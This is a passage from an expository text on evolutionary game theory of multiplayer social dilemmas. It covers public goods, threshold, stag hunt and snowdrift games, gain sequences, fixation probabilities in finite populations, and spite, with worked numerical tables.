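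Broom and colleagues use this effect to divide social dilemmas into two types. In a commons dilemma, an extra cooperator never benefits anyone already in the group. In a public goods dilemma, an extra cooperator benefits someone in at least some groups. A public goods dilemma is "pure" if an extra cooperator never harms anyone. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) describes cooperators in a public goods dilemma as producing something, and those in a commons dilemma as typically restraining their use of something that already exists. The standard example of a commons is a pasture open to all herders, where each herder gains from adding a cow but everyone shares the damage.

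The hawk-dove game for groups is a commons dilemma. Doves share a resource V equally if there are no hawks and get nothing otherwise. Hawks fight until one of them has all of V, and each defeated hawk loses K. Every additional player is either someone else to share with or another opponent. Another example is deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, where cooperating means staying at home. In a six-player version by Peña and Nöldeke, going out is worth 1 if at most two others go and 0 if more do, while staying at home is worth 1/3. An extra person who stays at home doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, so this game is also a commons dilemma by the test of Broom and colleagues.

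Some games combine production with an existing stock. Suppose a shared pool already holds the equivalent of f contributions. A new contributor raises everyone's share only if the current share is less than one contribution. If f is at least the maximum number of co-players, the share never falls below one contribution, and the game is a commons dilemma. Otherwise it is a public goods dilemma.

### The main games and their gain sequences

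The games below are all public goods dilemmas. In the linear public goods game, each contributor pays c into a pool, which grows by the multiplication factor r and is then divided equally among all n members. In the synergistic or discounted version, which Hauert and colleagues introduced, each further contribution is worth δ times as much as the last: more if δ > 1, less if δ < 1. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough to give everyone a benefit B. A threshold public good needs θ contributors. In the N-person stag hunt, the pool works as in the linear game, but only if there are at least θ contributors. In the N-person snowdrift game, drivers stuck behind a snowdrift all get home if anyone clears it, and those who shovel share the work. (The N in these names is the size of the group, n.)

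| Game | Cooperator's payoff a_k | Defector's payoff b_k | Gain from switching d_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | rc(k + 1)/n − c | rck/n | rc/n − c |
| Synergistic or discounted public goods | (rc/n)(1 + δ + ... + δ^k) − c | 0 if k = 0, otherwise (rc/n)(1 + ... + δ^(k−1)) | (rc/n)δ^k − c |
| Volunteer's dilemma | B − c | 0 if k = 0, otherwise B | B − c if k = 0, otherwise −c |
| Threshold public good | B − c if k ≥ θ − 1, otherwise −c | B if k ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | B − c if k = θ − 1, otherwise −c |
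| N-person stag hunt | rc(k + 1)/n − c if k ≥ θ − 1, otherwise −c | rck/n if k ≥ θ, otherwise 0 | −c if k < θ − 1; rcθ/n − c if k = θ − 1; rc/n − c if k ≥ θ |
| N-person snowdrift | B − c/(k + 1) | 0 if k = 0, otherwise B | B − c if k = 0, otherwise −c/(k + 1) |

All members of a group receive the same benefit in these games, so defectors are ahead of cooperators by exactly what each cooperator pays. The within-group temptation is therefore always present, as *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) notes for the linear game and the volunteer's dilemma. The games differ in their gains from switching, calculated here for groups of five with c = 1:

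| Game | d_0 | d_1 | d_2 | d_3 | d_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, r = 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Discounted, r = 8, δ = 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Synergistic, r = 1, δ = 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, B = 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Threshold, B = 5, θ = 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt, r = 3, θ = 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
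| Snowdrift, B = 5 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.2 |

Peña and Nöldeke classify games by the signs in such sequences. If no gain is positive and at least one is negative, the game is a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma. If the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, it is a snowdrift game, which here includes the volunteer's dilemma and the discounted game. If they change once from negative to positive, it is a stag hunt, like the synergistic game. In the threshold game, the gains change from negative to positive and back, because a player benefits from contributing only if that contribution completes the threshold. Peña and Nöldeke suggest the name "stagdrift" for this pattern, which two-player games cannot have because they have only two gains.

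The usual names can therefore be misleading. With these numbers, the N-person stag hunt has the signs of a stagdrift game, because each extra contribution after the threshold is met returns only 0.6 to the contributor. It would have the signs of a stag hunt if all five players had to contribute. With r = 1.5 and θ = 3, even the contribution that meets the threshold would return 0.9, and the game would be a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma.

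Group size can also affect whether a dilemma is strict. The linear game with r = 3 is a strict dilemma in groups of four or more. In a pair, a player who contributes 1 gets back 1.5, so switching to defection would lower their payoff, although a defector still earns more than a contributor in the same pair.

### Why most group games are not sums of pairwise games

A group of five can be treated as ten pairs, with each member playing a two-player game against each of the other four, only if a_k and b_k each rise in equal steps as k increases. In pairwise play, each co-player who switches from defection to cooperation adds the same amount to a player's payoff, whatever the others do.

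The linear public goods game meets this condition, since each contributing co-player adds rc/n. It is equivalent to a set of two-player games in which a cooperator gives rc/n to the other player at a cost of c(1 − r/n)/(n − 1). In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, a contributor gives 0.6 to each of four co-players at a cost of 0.1 per pair, for a total cost of 0.4. This matches the gain of −0.4 in the table. *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies* uses this equivalence to treat one round of a public goods game as n − 1 prisoner's dilemmas for each player. Because of the equivalence, the two-player results also apply to the linear game, which has an exact solution.

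In groups of three or more, the only other game in the table that meets the condition is the synergistic or discounted game at δ = 1, where it becomes the linear game. In the three-player threshold example, a contributor's payoff is −1, 4 or 4 when zero, one or two co-players contribute. The first contributing co-player adds 5 and the second adds nothing, so the value of one co-player's contribution depends on what the other does. No set of pairwise payoffs can represent that dependence. The stag hunt and snowdrift payoffs listed here therefore cannot be simplified to a two-player matrix, although Gokhale and Traulsen remark that multiplayer versions of these games can be.

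### What stays fixed when groups grow

The sensible quantity to hold constant as groups grow depends on the kind of benefit. A meerkat's alarm call warns every listener, so the benefit per member can stay constant as the group grows. When hunters divide a carcass, the total benefit stays constant and each share shrinks as more hunters join.

In the linear game, comparing group sizes requires choosing whether to keep the multiplication factor r fixed or change it with group size. With c = 1 and r = 3, switching to cooperation changes a player's payoff by −0.4 in groups of five and −0.7 in groups of ten. Keeping the change at −0.4 in groups of ten would require r = 6, so that each contribution still returned 0.6 to every member. The same choice arises in studies of human behaviour. A model in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* predicts that people contribute more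 in larger groups if this return per member is fixed, but cooperate less in larger groups in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed cost and benefit. Sadekar and colleagues, whose players interact in both pairs and threes, make a three-player game worth two pairwise games by doubling the payoffs that also occur in the pairwise game.

Thresholds add a further choice, because θ can be a fixed number of contributors or a fixed share of the group. The example game shows how much these decisions matter. In a pair, both players must contribute to get a benefit of 5 each, at a cost of 1. There are three natural ways to extend this game to groups of three. The fixation probabilities below are calculated for a population of ten with exponential fitness and w = 1:

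| What stays fixed | Game for three players | ρ_C in pairs | ρ_C in groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per member and number of contributors needed | Two must contribute; each member gets 5 | 0.070 | 0.114 |
| Total benefit and number of contributors needed | Two must contribute; each member gets 3.33 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Benefit per member and share of contributors needed | All three must contribute; each member gets 5 | 0.070 | 0.008 |

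The larger group helps cooperators if each member still gets 5, because rare cooperators, as before, meet each other more often. It harms them if a total of 10 is divided among three members, because this reduces what each member gets from a success by a third, which more than cancels the advantage. It also harms them if all three must contribute, because even a group with two cooperators then produces nothing.

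The same reversal can occur in very large populations. In *Group size effects in social evolution*, Peña and Nöldeke (2018) studied a threshold game in which at least three members must contribute, each at a cost of 1, for the group to benefit. Cooperators do better than defectors only once they make up a certain share of the population. This share is about 40% in groups of four that divide a total benefit of 14. In groups of five, it falls to 32% if each member still gets 3.5, but rises to 42% if the five divide the same 14. If groups of four divide 20 instead, moving to groups of five lowers the share whether the benefit per member or the total benefit stays the same.

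## The linear public goods game solved exactly

In the linear public goods game, each contribution is worth rc/n to every group member. Average payoffs therefore depend only on how many contributors a player's group contains on average. With the earlier averages for randomly formed groups, the payoffs are

π_C(i) = (rc/n)[1 + (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1)] − c

π_D(i) = (rc/n)(n − 1)i/(N − 1)

and the payoff difference is

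Δπ = (rc/n)(N − n)/(N − 1) − c

The number of cooperators, i, cancels out of the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator is therefore ahead or behind by the same amount whether it is alone among defectors or one of many, which is why the game has an exact solution. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, obtain the same difference by summing over all possible groups.

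Selection favours cooperation only if Δπ is positive, which requires

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n)

In a population of 100, r must exceed 2.02 for pairs, 5.21 for groups of five, 11 for groups of ten and 99 for groups of fifty. If the whole population plays as one group, Δπ is −c and no multiplication factor is large enough. In a very large population, the condition becomes r > n, so contributors must get back more than they put in. When r < n, full defection is the only stable state of an infinite population, as *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) notes. Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, finds the same condition in a population split into many large subpopulations if cooperators and defectors migrate at the same rate.

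Few real public goods are linear. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) quotes Archetti and Scheuring, who knew of no linear examples outside behavioural experiments. But the factor (N − n)/(N − 1) does not depend on linearity, so part of the solution also applies to other public goods.

### Cooperators and defectors in separate groups

The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) comes from the earlier comparison of one cooperator with one defector: it is the probability that the two play in different groups. In the same group they receive the same benefit, so a cooperator gains the extra benefit of its own contribution over the defector only when they are apart. It pays c either way. For any public good to which each contributor pays the same cost, therefore,

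Δπ(i) = [(N − n)/(N − 1)] × E[extra benefit from one more contributor] − c

where E is the average over co-players drawn from the other N − 2 individuals. In the linear game the extra benefit is always rc/n.

Even when the extra benefit varies, its average over all population states is simple. As i runs from 1 to N − 1, the number of cooperators among the other N − 2 individuals takes each value from 0 to N − 2 once. Each number of contributing co-players, from 0 to n − 1, is then equally likely overall, and the extra benefits add up to the full benefit of a group in which everyone contributes. With exponential fitness, ρ_C therefore exceeds ρ_D exactly when (N − n)/(N − 1) times one nth of that full benefit exceeds c. Hauert and McAvoy reach the corresponding condition, under weak selection, for a game whose multiplication factor changes with the number of contributors. A cooperator is more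 likely to take over than a defector if the factor when everyone in the group contributes exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), regardless of its value when fewer contribute.

### Fixation at different group sizes

With exponential fitness, the transition ratio in the linear game is γ = exp(−wΔπ) for every i. The earlier formula for a constant ratio therefore applies:

ρ_C = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^N)

ρ_C exceeds both the neutral benchmark and ρ_D when Δπ is positive, and is below both when Δπ is negative. Increasing the selection strength w always moves ρ_C further in the same direction. In other group games, ρ_C can rise and then fall as w increases, although Wu and colleagues proved that it can change direction only once.

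The table gives calculated values for N = 100, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1. The neutral benchmark is 0.01. The last column is the share of time the population consists entirely of cooperators if mutations are rare and equally frequent in both directions.

| Group size n | Δπ | ρ_C | Time with cooperators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.048 | 99% |
| 3 | −0.020 | 0.0090 | 45% |
| 4 | −0.273 | 0.0019 | 6% |
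| 5 | −0.424 | 0.0006 | 1.5% |
| 10 | −0.727 | 0.00005 | 0.07% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.000005 | 0.005% |

Most of this decline comes from dividing the pool among more people. From pairs to groups of five, the return to a contributor drops from 1.5 to 0.6, while (N − n)/(N − 1) drops only from 0.99 to 0.96. If r instead grows with the group so that a contributor always gets back 1.5, only the second factor changes. Cooperators then keep their advantage until groups reach 34 members, where Δπ is zero. In larger groups selection opposes them, even though a contributor still gains 0.5 from each contribution.

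A constant disadvantage is also easy to offset. Nguyen and colleagues consider an institution that pays every cooperator a fixed reward. In groups of five, a reward of 0.424 would make the two types equal in every state of the population. To keep the population fully cooperative for a share s of the time, the reward must be at least

−Δπ + ln(s/(1 − s))/((N − 1)w)

For 90% of the time this comes to 0.646.

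### When a larger population helps

As in two-player games, an extra resident makes takeover harder but also changes the transition ratio γ. In the linear public goods game, it makes a cooperator and a defector less likely to share a group. This raises Δπ and lowers γ, which helps the cooperator.

If r is at most n, the harm always outweighs the help. To prove this, write u = 1/γ and M = γ^(N−1), so that

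ρ_C = (1 − u)/(M − u)

The ratio M = ρ_D/ρ_C equals exp(wc[(N − 1) − (r/n)(N − n)]), so each additional individual adds wc(1 − r/n) to the exponent. When r ≤ n, this amount is nonnegative, so M stays the same or grows, and a larger M lowers ρ_C. Adding an individual also lowers γ, which raises u and reduces the numerator and denominator by the same amount. Since γ > 1, M is also above 1 and the numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the fraction falls and every additional individual lowers ρ_C.

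At r = n, contributors get back exactly what they contribute, and in an infinite population neither type has an advantage. In a finite population, M is always exp(wc(n − 1)). With groups of three, c = 1 and w = 0.1, a defector is 1.22 times as likely to take over as a cooperator, whether the population has ten members or a million. Neill (2004) makes the related point that, for evolutionary stability, the difference between finite and infinite populations disappears as N grows in the hawk-dove game but matters at every finite size in some other games.

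When r exceeds n, cooperation can benefit from a larger population. These are calculated values for n = 5, r = 8 and c = w = 1:

| Population size N | Neutral benchmark 1/N | Δπ | ρ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Solving Δπ = 0 for N gives a critical population size of n(r − 1)/(r − n), which is 11.7 here, so selection favours cooperators from N = 12 onwards. As N increases further, ρ_C approaches 0.45. The strength of selection affects how ρ_C varies with N but not the critical size. At w = 0.1, ρ_C falls from 0.16 at N = 5 to about 0.051 near N = 56 and then rises towards 0.058. Both patterns are among the eight that Pires and Broom found in two-player games, as expected, because this game is equivalent to a set of pairwise games.

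However, someone who contributes 1 in this example gets back 1.6, so contributing is in the player's own interest. The game is a social dilemma only in that defectors earn more than contributors in the same group. In the strict dilemma, where r < n, selection opposes cooperation at every population size, and ρ_C falls as the population grows.

### Spite in small populations

Cooperators do badly at N = 5 and r = 8, even though contributing raises an individual's own payoff. If all five individuals contribute, each gets 7. If one stops, its payoff drops to 6.4 and the payoffs of the other four drop to 5.4. The defector loses 0.6 but each of the others loses 1.6, so it is now ahead by 1. Its descendants take over with probability 0.64, against a neutral value of 0.2, and if they do, everyone's payoff falls to zero.

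This is spite, as in the earlier two-player example. It can succeed because the population size is fixed, so reproduction depends on relative rather than absolute payoff. With N = 20 and groups of five, the same defector still gets 6.4, but each contributor now shares a group with it only 4 times in 19. Contributors average 6.66, more than the defector, because it harms too few of them.

Defectors still earn more than contributors in every mixed group, even in the population of 20. Hauert and McAvoy explain the reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group fails for the population as a whole. With ten contributors in the population, a contributor's group has 2.89 contributors on average and a defector's has 2.11. The difference is (N − n)/(N − 1) = 15/19. At 1.6 per contributor, it is worth 1.26, which is more than the cost of 1. When everyone plays in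 one group, this difference disappears and nothing offsets the cost. Hauert and McAvoy show that the transition ratio is then exp(wc), however large r is.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot displace. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea to finite populations and found that spite is a general feature of them. Individuals with such a strategy act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and more so the smaller the population. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, shows that for groups of n, a mutant must not earn more than the average of the other N − 1 individuals, of whom n − 1 share its group and N − n do not. For a defector among contributors in the linear game, this condition gives exactly the threshold r = n(N − 1)/(N − n).

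Ireland applied the condition to firms that choose how much to produce and compare their profits with those of others. Their markup of price over cost, as a share of the price, is (N − n)/(N − 1) times that of self-interested firms in a market of n. If all N firms sell in one market, the markup is zero, because cutting output would help a firm's rivals more than the firm itself.

Players may not copy a spiteful mutant that itself loses. In one of Ireland's examples, a mutant loses 1, its opponent loses 10 and two players in another game gain 2 each. The mutant does better than the others' average of −2, but the two players who gained have little reason to imitate it. Ireland therefore also considers a rule under which only mutants that at least break even can spread. That rule would not stop the defector in the population of five, because it still earns 6.4.

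Greater benefits can increase the advantage of spite. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give its partner b and gets none of b back. Nguyen and colleagues give the payoff difference as −(c + b/(N − 1)). With c = 1 and N = 10, raising b from 3 to 12 increases the cooperator's deficit from 1.33 to 2.33. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* credits Forber and Smead with the observation that larger benefits from prosocial behaviour can make selection favour spite. In the linear public goods game, by contrast, contributors share in what they produce, so a higher r helps them whenever N exceeds n.

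People sometimes behave as if rank mattered more than payoff. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, ran some public goods experiments in which contributing everything paid best and others in which contributing nothing did. Participants fell short of full contribution in the first case by at least as much as they exceeded zero in the second. The researchers concluded that participants cared first about their ranking. When Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) repeated the experiment in China, the results differed significantly from those in Japan, so the tendency is not equally strong everywhere. These experiments concern deliberate choices, but the evolutionary model does not require players to care about rank.

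### Insuperable strategies

Chalub and Souza call a strategy insuperable if a player who uses it can never earn less than an opponent. In a group game, defection is insuperable if defectors never earn less than cooperators in the same group. It is dominant if switching to it always increases a player's own payoff. In the linear game, defection is insuperable for every multiplication factor r, but dominant only if r is less than the group size n.

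Chalub and Souza's main multiplayer example is a linear game played by the whole population as one group, with a contribution of 1. If r exceeds N, each contribution returns more than 1 to the contributor, so players who want the highest payoff should contribute. Defectors still always earn 1 more than contributors, so selection favours them. Chalub and Souza describe a sharp change at N = r, below which evolution and self-interest lead to different outcomes. Only the self-interested choice changes there. Selection favours defectors on both sides, because in this example the group grows with the population.

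If group size stays at n and r is larger than n, population growth does change the direction of selection. A defector among contributors is then dominated but outscores any contributor it meets, so Chalub and Souza's two critical population sizes apply to it. Substituting the payoffs of the equivalent pairwise game into their formulas gives n(r − 1)/(r − n) for both, so no range of population sizes lies between the two regimes.

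Hawk is another insuperable strategy, since a hawk beats a dove and ties with another hawk. Chalub and Souza considered a game with a resource worth 3 and a fighting cost of 10. They calculated that, under weak selection, a single hawk among doves is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant in populations of up to 13, and less likely in larger ones.

They also proved that every symmetric two-player game has an insuperable strategy, although it may involve choosing at random. Their example of a three-player game with no insuperable fixed action is *zerinho-ou-um*, a Brazilian children's game in which each player shows either no fingers or one. If only two players match, they win and the third is out. Either action can be the odd one out.

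## Transition ratios that fall and then rise

The transition ratio γ_i is constant in the linear public goods game and never changes direction in a two-player game. With three or more players, it can fall and then rise, as it did in the three-player threshold example.

The ratio can change direction because of how average payoffs depend on i. A defector's chance of drawing k cooperating co-players contains (i choose k), a product of k factors linear in i, and (N − i − 1 choose n − 1 − k), a product of n − 1 − k more. Their product is a polynomial of degree n − 1, as Wu and colleagues point out, and the payoff difference Δπ(i) is a sum of such polynomials. For groups of three, Δπ(i) can be quadratic, and for groups of n it can change direction up to n − 2 times. Under exponential fitness, the ratio changes direction wherever Δπ(i) does.

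In a very large population, where only the gains from switching count, each co-player is a cooperator with probability x = i/N, and Δπ becomes

g(x) = Σ_k (n−1 choose k) x^k (1−x)^(n−1−k) d_k

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* identifies g as a polynomial in Bernstein form, which is widely used in computer-aided design because the shape of the curve follows the shape of its list of coefficients. Here the coefficients are the gains d_k. The curve starts at d_0, ends at d_(n−1), and has the slope

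g′(x) = (n − 1) Σ_k (n−2 choose k) x^k (1−x)^(n−2−k) (d_(k+1) − d_k)

If the gains never fall from one k to the next, no term in this sum is negative, so g never falls. Likewise, g never rises if the gains never rise. The ratio can therefore change direction only if there are more than two players and the gain sequence also changes direction. If the sequence rises and then falls, so does g.

The rule about gains that only rise or only fall also holds exactly in finite populations when every contributor to the public good pays the same cost. The earlier formula for such games averages the extra benefit of one more contributor over co-players drawn from the other N − 2 individuals, and adding a cooperator to that pool can only shift the draw towards more contributors.

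### Group games whose ratios never turn

In the volunteer's dilemma, a contribution makes a difference only if nobody else contributes, so g(x) = B(1 − x)^(n−1) − c. As cooperators become more common, g steadily falls and γ steadily rises, whatever the group size.

Synergistic and discounted public goods follow the same rule. Their gains are (rc/n)δ^k − c, which only rise if δ > 1 and only fall if δ < 1. Hauert and colleagues had biological cases of both in mind. The first yeast cell to release sugar may save its neighbours from starving, while further sugar is worth less and less to cells that are nearly full. In some enzyme reactions, by contrast, efficiency rises faster than the concentration of the enzyme. The average of δ^k over random groups has a simple form, which gives

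g(x) = (rc/n)[1 + (δ − 1)x]^(n−1) − c

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, use this expression to map the possible outcomes. Rare cooperators have the advantage if r > n, and common cooperators have it if r > n/δ^(n−1). Between these two values, the payoffs of the two types are equal at exactly one share of cooperators:

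x* = [(n/r)^(1/(n−1)) − 1]/(δ − 1)

In the discounted game from the earlier table (n = 5, r = 8, δ = 0.5), cooperators have the advantage when their share of the population is below x* = 0.22. In the synergistic game (r = 1, δ = 2), they have the advantage when their share is above x* = 0.50. In both games γ crosses 1 once, as in the two-player hawk-dove game and stag hunt. Simulations by Llabrés and colleagues with 12,000 individuals agree closely with the formula.

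Whether the ratio changes direction can depend on the fitness rule. Under the linear rule, synergistic and discounted goods still give ratios that never change direction in a large population, because both average payoffs are linear functions of [1 + (δ − 1)x]^(n−1). In other games with falling gains, the ratio can rise and then fall. Suppose that in groups of three the first contribution is worth 10 to every member, the second and third are worth 9 each, and contributing costs 10. With w = 0.5, the linear rule gives a ratio of 1 when cooperators are very rare, 1.08 when they make up 30% of the population and 1.05 when nearly everyone cooperates. Under the exponential rule, the ratio for the same game only rises.

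### Sign changes and equilibria

An interior equilibrium is a share of cooperators between 0 and 1 at which g(x) = 0. It is stable if cooperators do better than defectors just below it and worse just above it, and unstable in the opposite case. In a finite population, γ crosses 1 at this point, but chance eventually carries the population past even a stable equilibrium.

Finding these points directly requires solving an equation of degree n − 1, which has no general algebraic solution for groups of more than five. But *Gains from switching* shows that the signs of the gains are often enough. The number of interior equilibria equals the number of sign changes in the gain sequence, ignoring zeros, or is smaller by an even number. A point where g touches zero without crossing it counts twice. The sign of the first nonzero gain determines whether cooperators have the advantage when rare, and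 the sign of the last determines whether they have it when common.

One sign change therefore guarantees one equilibrium. Two sign changes allow two equilibria or none, depending on the height of the peak or the depth of the trough of g.

A sequence of n gains has at most n − 1 sign changes, so there are at most n − 1 interior equilibria. Gokhale and Traulsen stress that even gains of alternating sign do not guarantee that many. Peña and Nöldeke give an example with three equilibria. Groups of ten need seven contributors to give everyone a benefit of 5, contributing costs 1, and the contributors also share a reward of 1.5. A lone contributor gains 0.5 because of the reward, a second would lose by contributing, and a seventh would gain again. As cooperators become more common in a large population, γ therefore starts below 1, rises above it, falls below it and rises above it again.

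Hauert and colleagues expected up to n − 1 equilibria in a game where the benefits of a public good accumulate at different rates for cooperators and defectors. *Gains from switching* corrects this estimate by counting sign changes in the gain sequence. The sequence changes direction at most once, so it changes sign at most twice, and the game has at most two equilibria for any group size.

### Three contributors in a group of five

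Take a threshold public good with groups of five, a threshold θ of three contributors, a benefit B of 8 to every member and a cost c of 1. The gain sequence is −1, −1, 7, −1, −1. A player gains by contributing only when exactly two of the four co-players contribute, which makes the player's own contribution pivotal. This has probability 6x²(1 − x)² in a large population, so

g(x) = 48x²(1 − x)² − 1

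With w = 1, the transition ratio γ is 2.72 when cooperators are very rare, falls to 0.14 when they make up half the population, and returns to 2.72 when nearly everyone cooperates. It crosses 1 when the fraction of cooperators, x, is 0.175 and again when it is 0.825. At both points, the probability of being pivotal equals the cost-to-benefit ratio, 1/8.

The table shows the progress of a cooperator's descendants in a population of 100 and was calculated with the exact finite-population formula. The last column is the probability that cooperators take over the population from that point.

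| Number of cooperators i | Δπ(i) | γ_i | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 2.72 | 0.0000009 |
| 10 | −0.70 | 2.01 | 0.006 |
| 18 | −0.06 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 1.94 | 0.14 | nearly 1 |
| 82 | −0.06 | 1.07 | nearly 1 |
| 99 | −1.00 | 2.72 | nearly 1 |

One or two cooperators produce no benefit, because no group can contain three contributors. They still bear the full cost of contributing, and the next change in their number is 2.7 times as likely to be a loss as a gain. A third cooperator makes success possible, but the three are rarely in the same group. Even with ten cooperators, a contribution so rarely brings a group up to the threshold that their payoff is still 0.70 below that of defectors. Almost every lineage of cooperators dies out while their numbers are this low, so the fixation probability ρ_C is about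 1 in 1.2 million, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral mutant.

From 19 cooperators onwards, selection increases their number. Takeover is almost certain by 25, even though the ratio rises above 1 again at 82. Most groups then have three contributors even without a given player's help, so defectors collect the 8 and avoid the cost of contributing. This second disadvantage hardly affects ρ_C, because it multiplies a product of earlier ratios that is already tiny, but it lengthens the time to fixation. The population stays around 82 cooperators for roughly ten million steps, about a thousand times as long as a neutral takeover, before the last defectors die out by chance.

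The ratio γ can also fall and then rise without crossing 1. If B is 2.5, the pivotal gain is 1.5 and the sequence still has two sign changes. But even at x = 0.5, a player is pivotal only 37.5% of the time, so cooperating brings in 0.94 on average for a cost of 1. Cooperators therefore earn less than defectors at every share of cooperators, and γ falls from 2.72 to 1.06 before rising again. Cooperators earn more than defectors at some share only if B is above 2.67.

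The pattern does not require a sharp threshold. It can also occur with a smooth S-shaped benefit, where each further contribution first adds more than the one before and later adds less. For example, if successive contributions in a five-player game add 0.58, 1.80, 2.87, 1.80 and 0.58 to each member's payoff, then with the same cost and w = 1, γ falls from 1.52 to 0.35 and rises back to 1.52, a gentler change than with a sharp threshold.

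### Stag hunts and snowdrifts for groups

The lion hunts mentioned earlier also have a threshold. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* that it takes at least three lionesses to drive prey into an ambush, and that four do better.

In the N-person stag hunt, the contribution that completes the threshold releases θ shares of rc/n at once, while each later one adds a single share. The gain sequence therefore rises and then falls, and g peaks at x = θ/n. For groups of five with θ = 3 and c = 1,

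g(x) = (r/5)(18x² − 32x³ + 15x⁴) − 1

The polynomial in brackets peaks at 1.512, when x = 0.6, so r must exceed 5/1.512 = 3.31 for cooperators to be ahead at any share. (The formula that Pacheco and colleagues print for the critical value of r/n is upside down and would give 1.512 here instead of 1/1.512.)

| Multiplication factor r | Where cooperators are ahead | γ near x = 0, at x = 0.6 and near x = 1 (w = 1) |
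|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nowhere | 2.72, 1.10, 1.49 |
| 4 | Between 41% and 82% | 2.72, 0.81, 1.22 |
| 6 | Above 29% | 2.72, 0.44, 0.82 |

With r = 6, contributors get back more than they contribute once the threshold is met, so cooperators never lose their advantage. The game has the same number of equilibria as an ordinary stag hunt, but the transition ratio still falls and then rises.

Pacheco and colleagues also examined small populations, with groups of ten, a threshold of five and r = 12. In a population of 20, cooperators are ahead only near the middle, when there are 8 to 11 of them. In a population of 40, defectors still have higher payoffs once 30 individuals cooperate, although the paper says that common cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage by that size. When nearly everyone cooperates, every group meets the threshold and the game reduces to the linear one, whose critical population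 size is 55 for these values. With r = 8, defectors are ahead in every state until the population reaches 25, when cooperators gain the advantage in a middle range.

*Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) adds a threshold θ to the game. Its examples include Amish neighbours building a church and residents stacking sandbags against a flood. If at least θ players contribute, they split the total cost c. Otherwise, each contributor pays c/θ and receives no benefit.

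If one contributor is enough, there is a single stable equilibrium, as in the volunteer's dilemma. But if contributors share the cost, the transition ratio rises and then falls, the reverse of its pattern in the threshold game. In the earlier table's game for groups of five, the gains drop from 4 to −0.5 and then rise to −0.2, because each contributor's share of the cost shrinks as more people contribute. With w = 1 and a large population, γ rises from 0.02 to 1.28 at x = 0.74 and then falls to 1.22. It crosses 1 only once, at x = 0.46.

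Souza and colleagues prove that if at least two contributors are needed, but not the whole group, there is a critical ratio of cost to benefit. Below it there are two interior equilibria, the lower one unstable and the upper one stable, and above it there are none. The critical ratio can exceed 1, so cooperators can do better than defectors even when the whole job costs more than any one person gains from it. For groups of five with a threshold of three, the critical ratio is about 1.24. *Gains from switching* later showed that the same pattern holds however the cost is spread, provided every contributor bears some of it, because the signs of the gains stay the same.

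Repeating a game can create a threshold that a single round lacks. That paper also covers reciprocators, who contribute to a linear public good in the first round and continue only if at least m members contributed in the previous round. A player whose contribution brings the total to m therefore keeps the other reciprocators contributing. Suppose groups of five play with r = 3, c = 1 and m = 3, and ten rounds follow the first. In a single round, contributing changes a player's payoff by −0.4 whatever the others do. Over all eleven rounds, the gains from reciprocating instead of always defecting are −0.4, −0.4, 7.6, −4.4 and −4.4 when zero, one, two, three and four of the other members reciprocate. The transition ratio, which is constant in the linear game, now falls steeply and then rises far above 1.

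### Two simple games in one population

Llabrés and colleagues found that the transition ratio can also change direction in populations where people play in groups of two different sizes. If the benefits are discounted in both sizes, or synergistic in both, the payoff difference still only falls or only rises. If they are discounted in one size and synergistic in the other, the payoff difference can change direction, and there can be up to two interior equilibria.

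For example, let 90% of interactions be in discounted pairs with δ = 0.5 and 10% in synergistic groups of three with δ = 3, with r = 2.1 and c = 1 in both. The average payoff difference is then

0.015 − 0.1925x + 0.28x²

Cooperators do better than defectors when they make up less than 9% of the population, worse between 9% and 60%, and better again above 60%. The first few cooperators do well because a contributor in a pair gets back slightly more than the cost of contributing. This advantage disappears as more of their partners also contribute, and synergy in the groups of three makes up for the loss only when cooperators are more common. Here γ rises and then falls, so a large population can settle either at a small minority of cooperators or at full cooperation, though neither game alone could produce both outcomes.

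### The pivotal probability and group size

The ratio can also turn as group size changes while the share of cooperators stays fixed. In a threshold game with a constant cost, group size affects g only through the probability that a player is pivotal:

(n−1 choose θ−1) x^(θ−1) (1 − x)^(n−θ)

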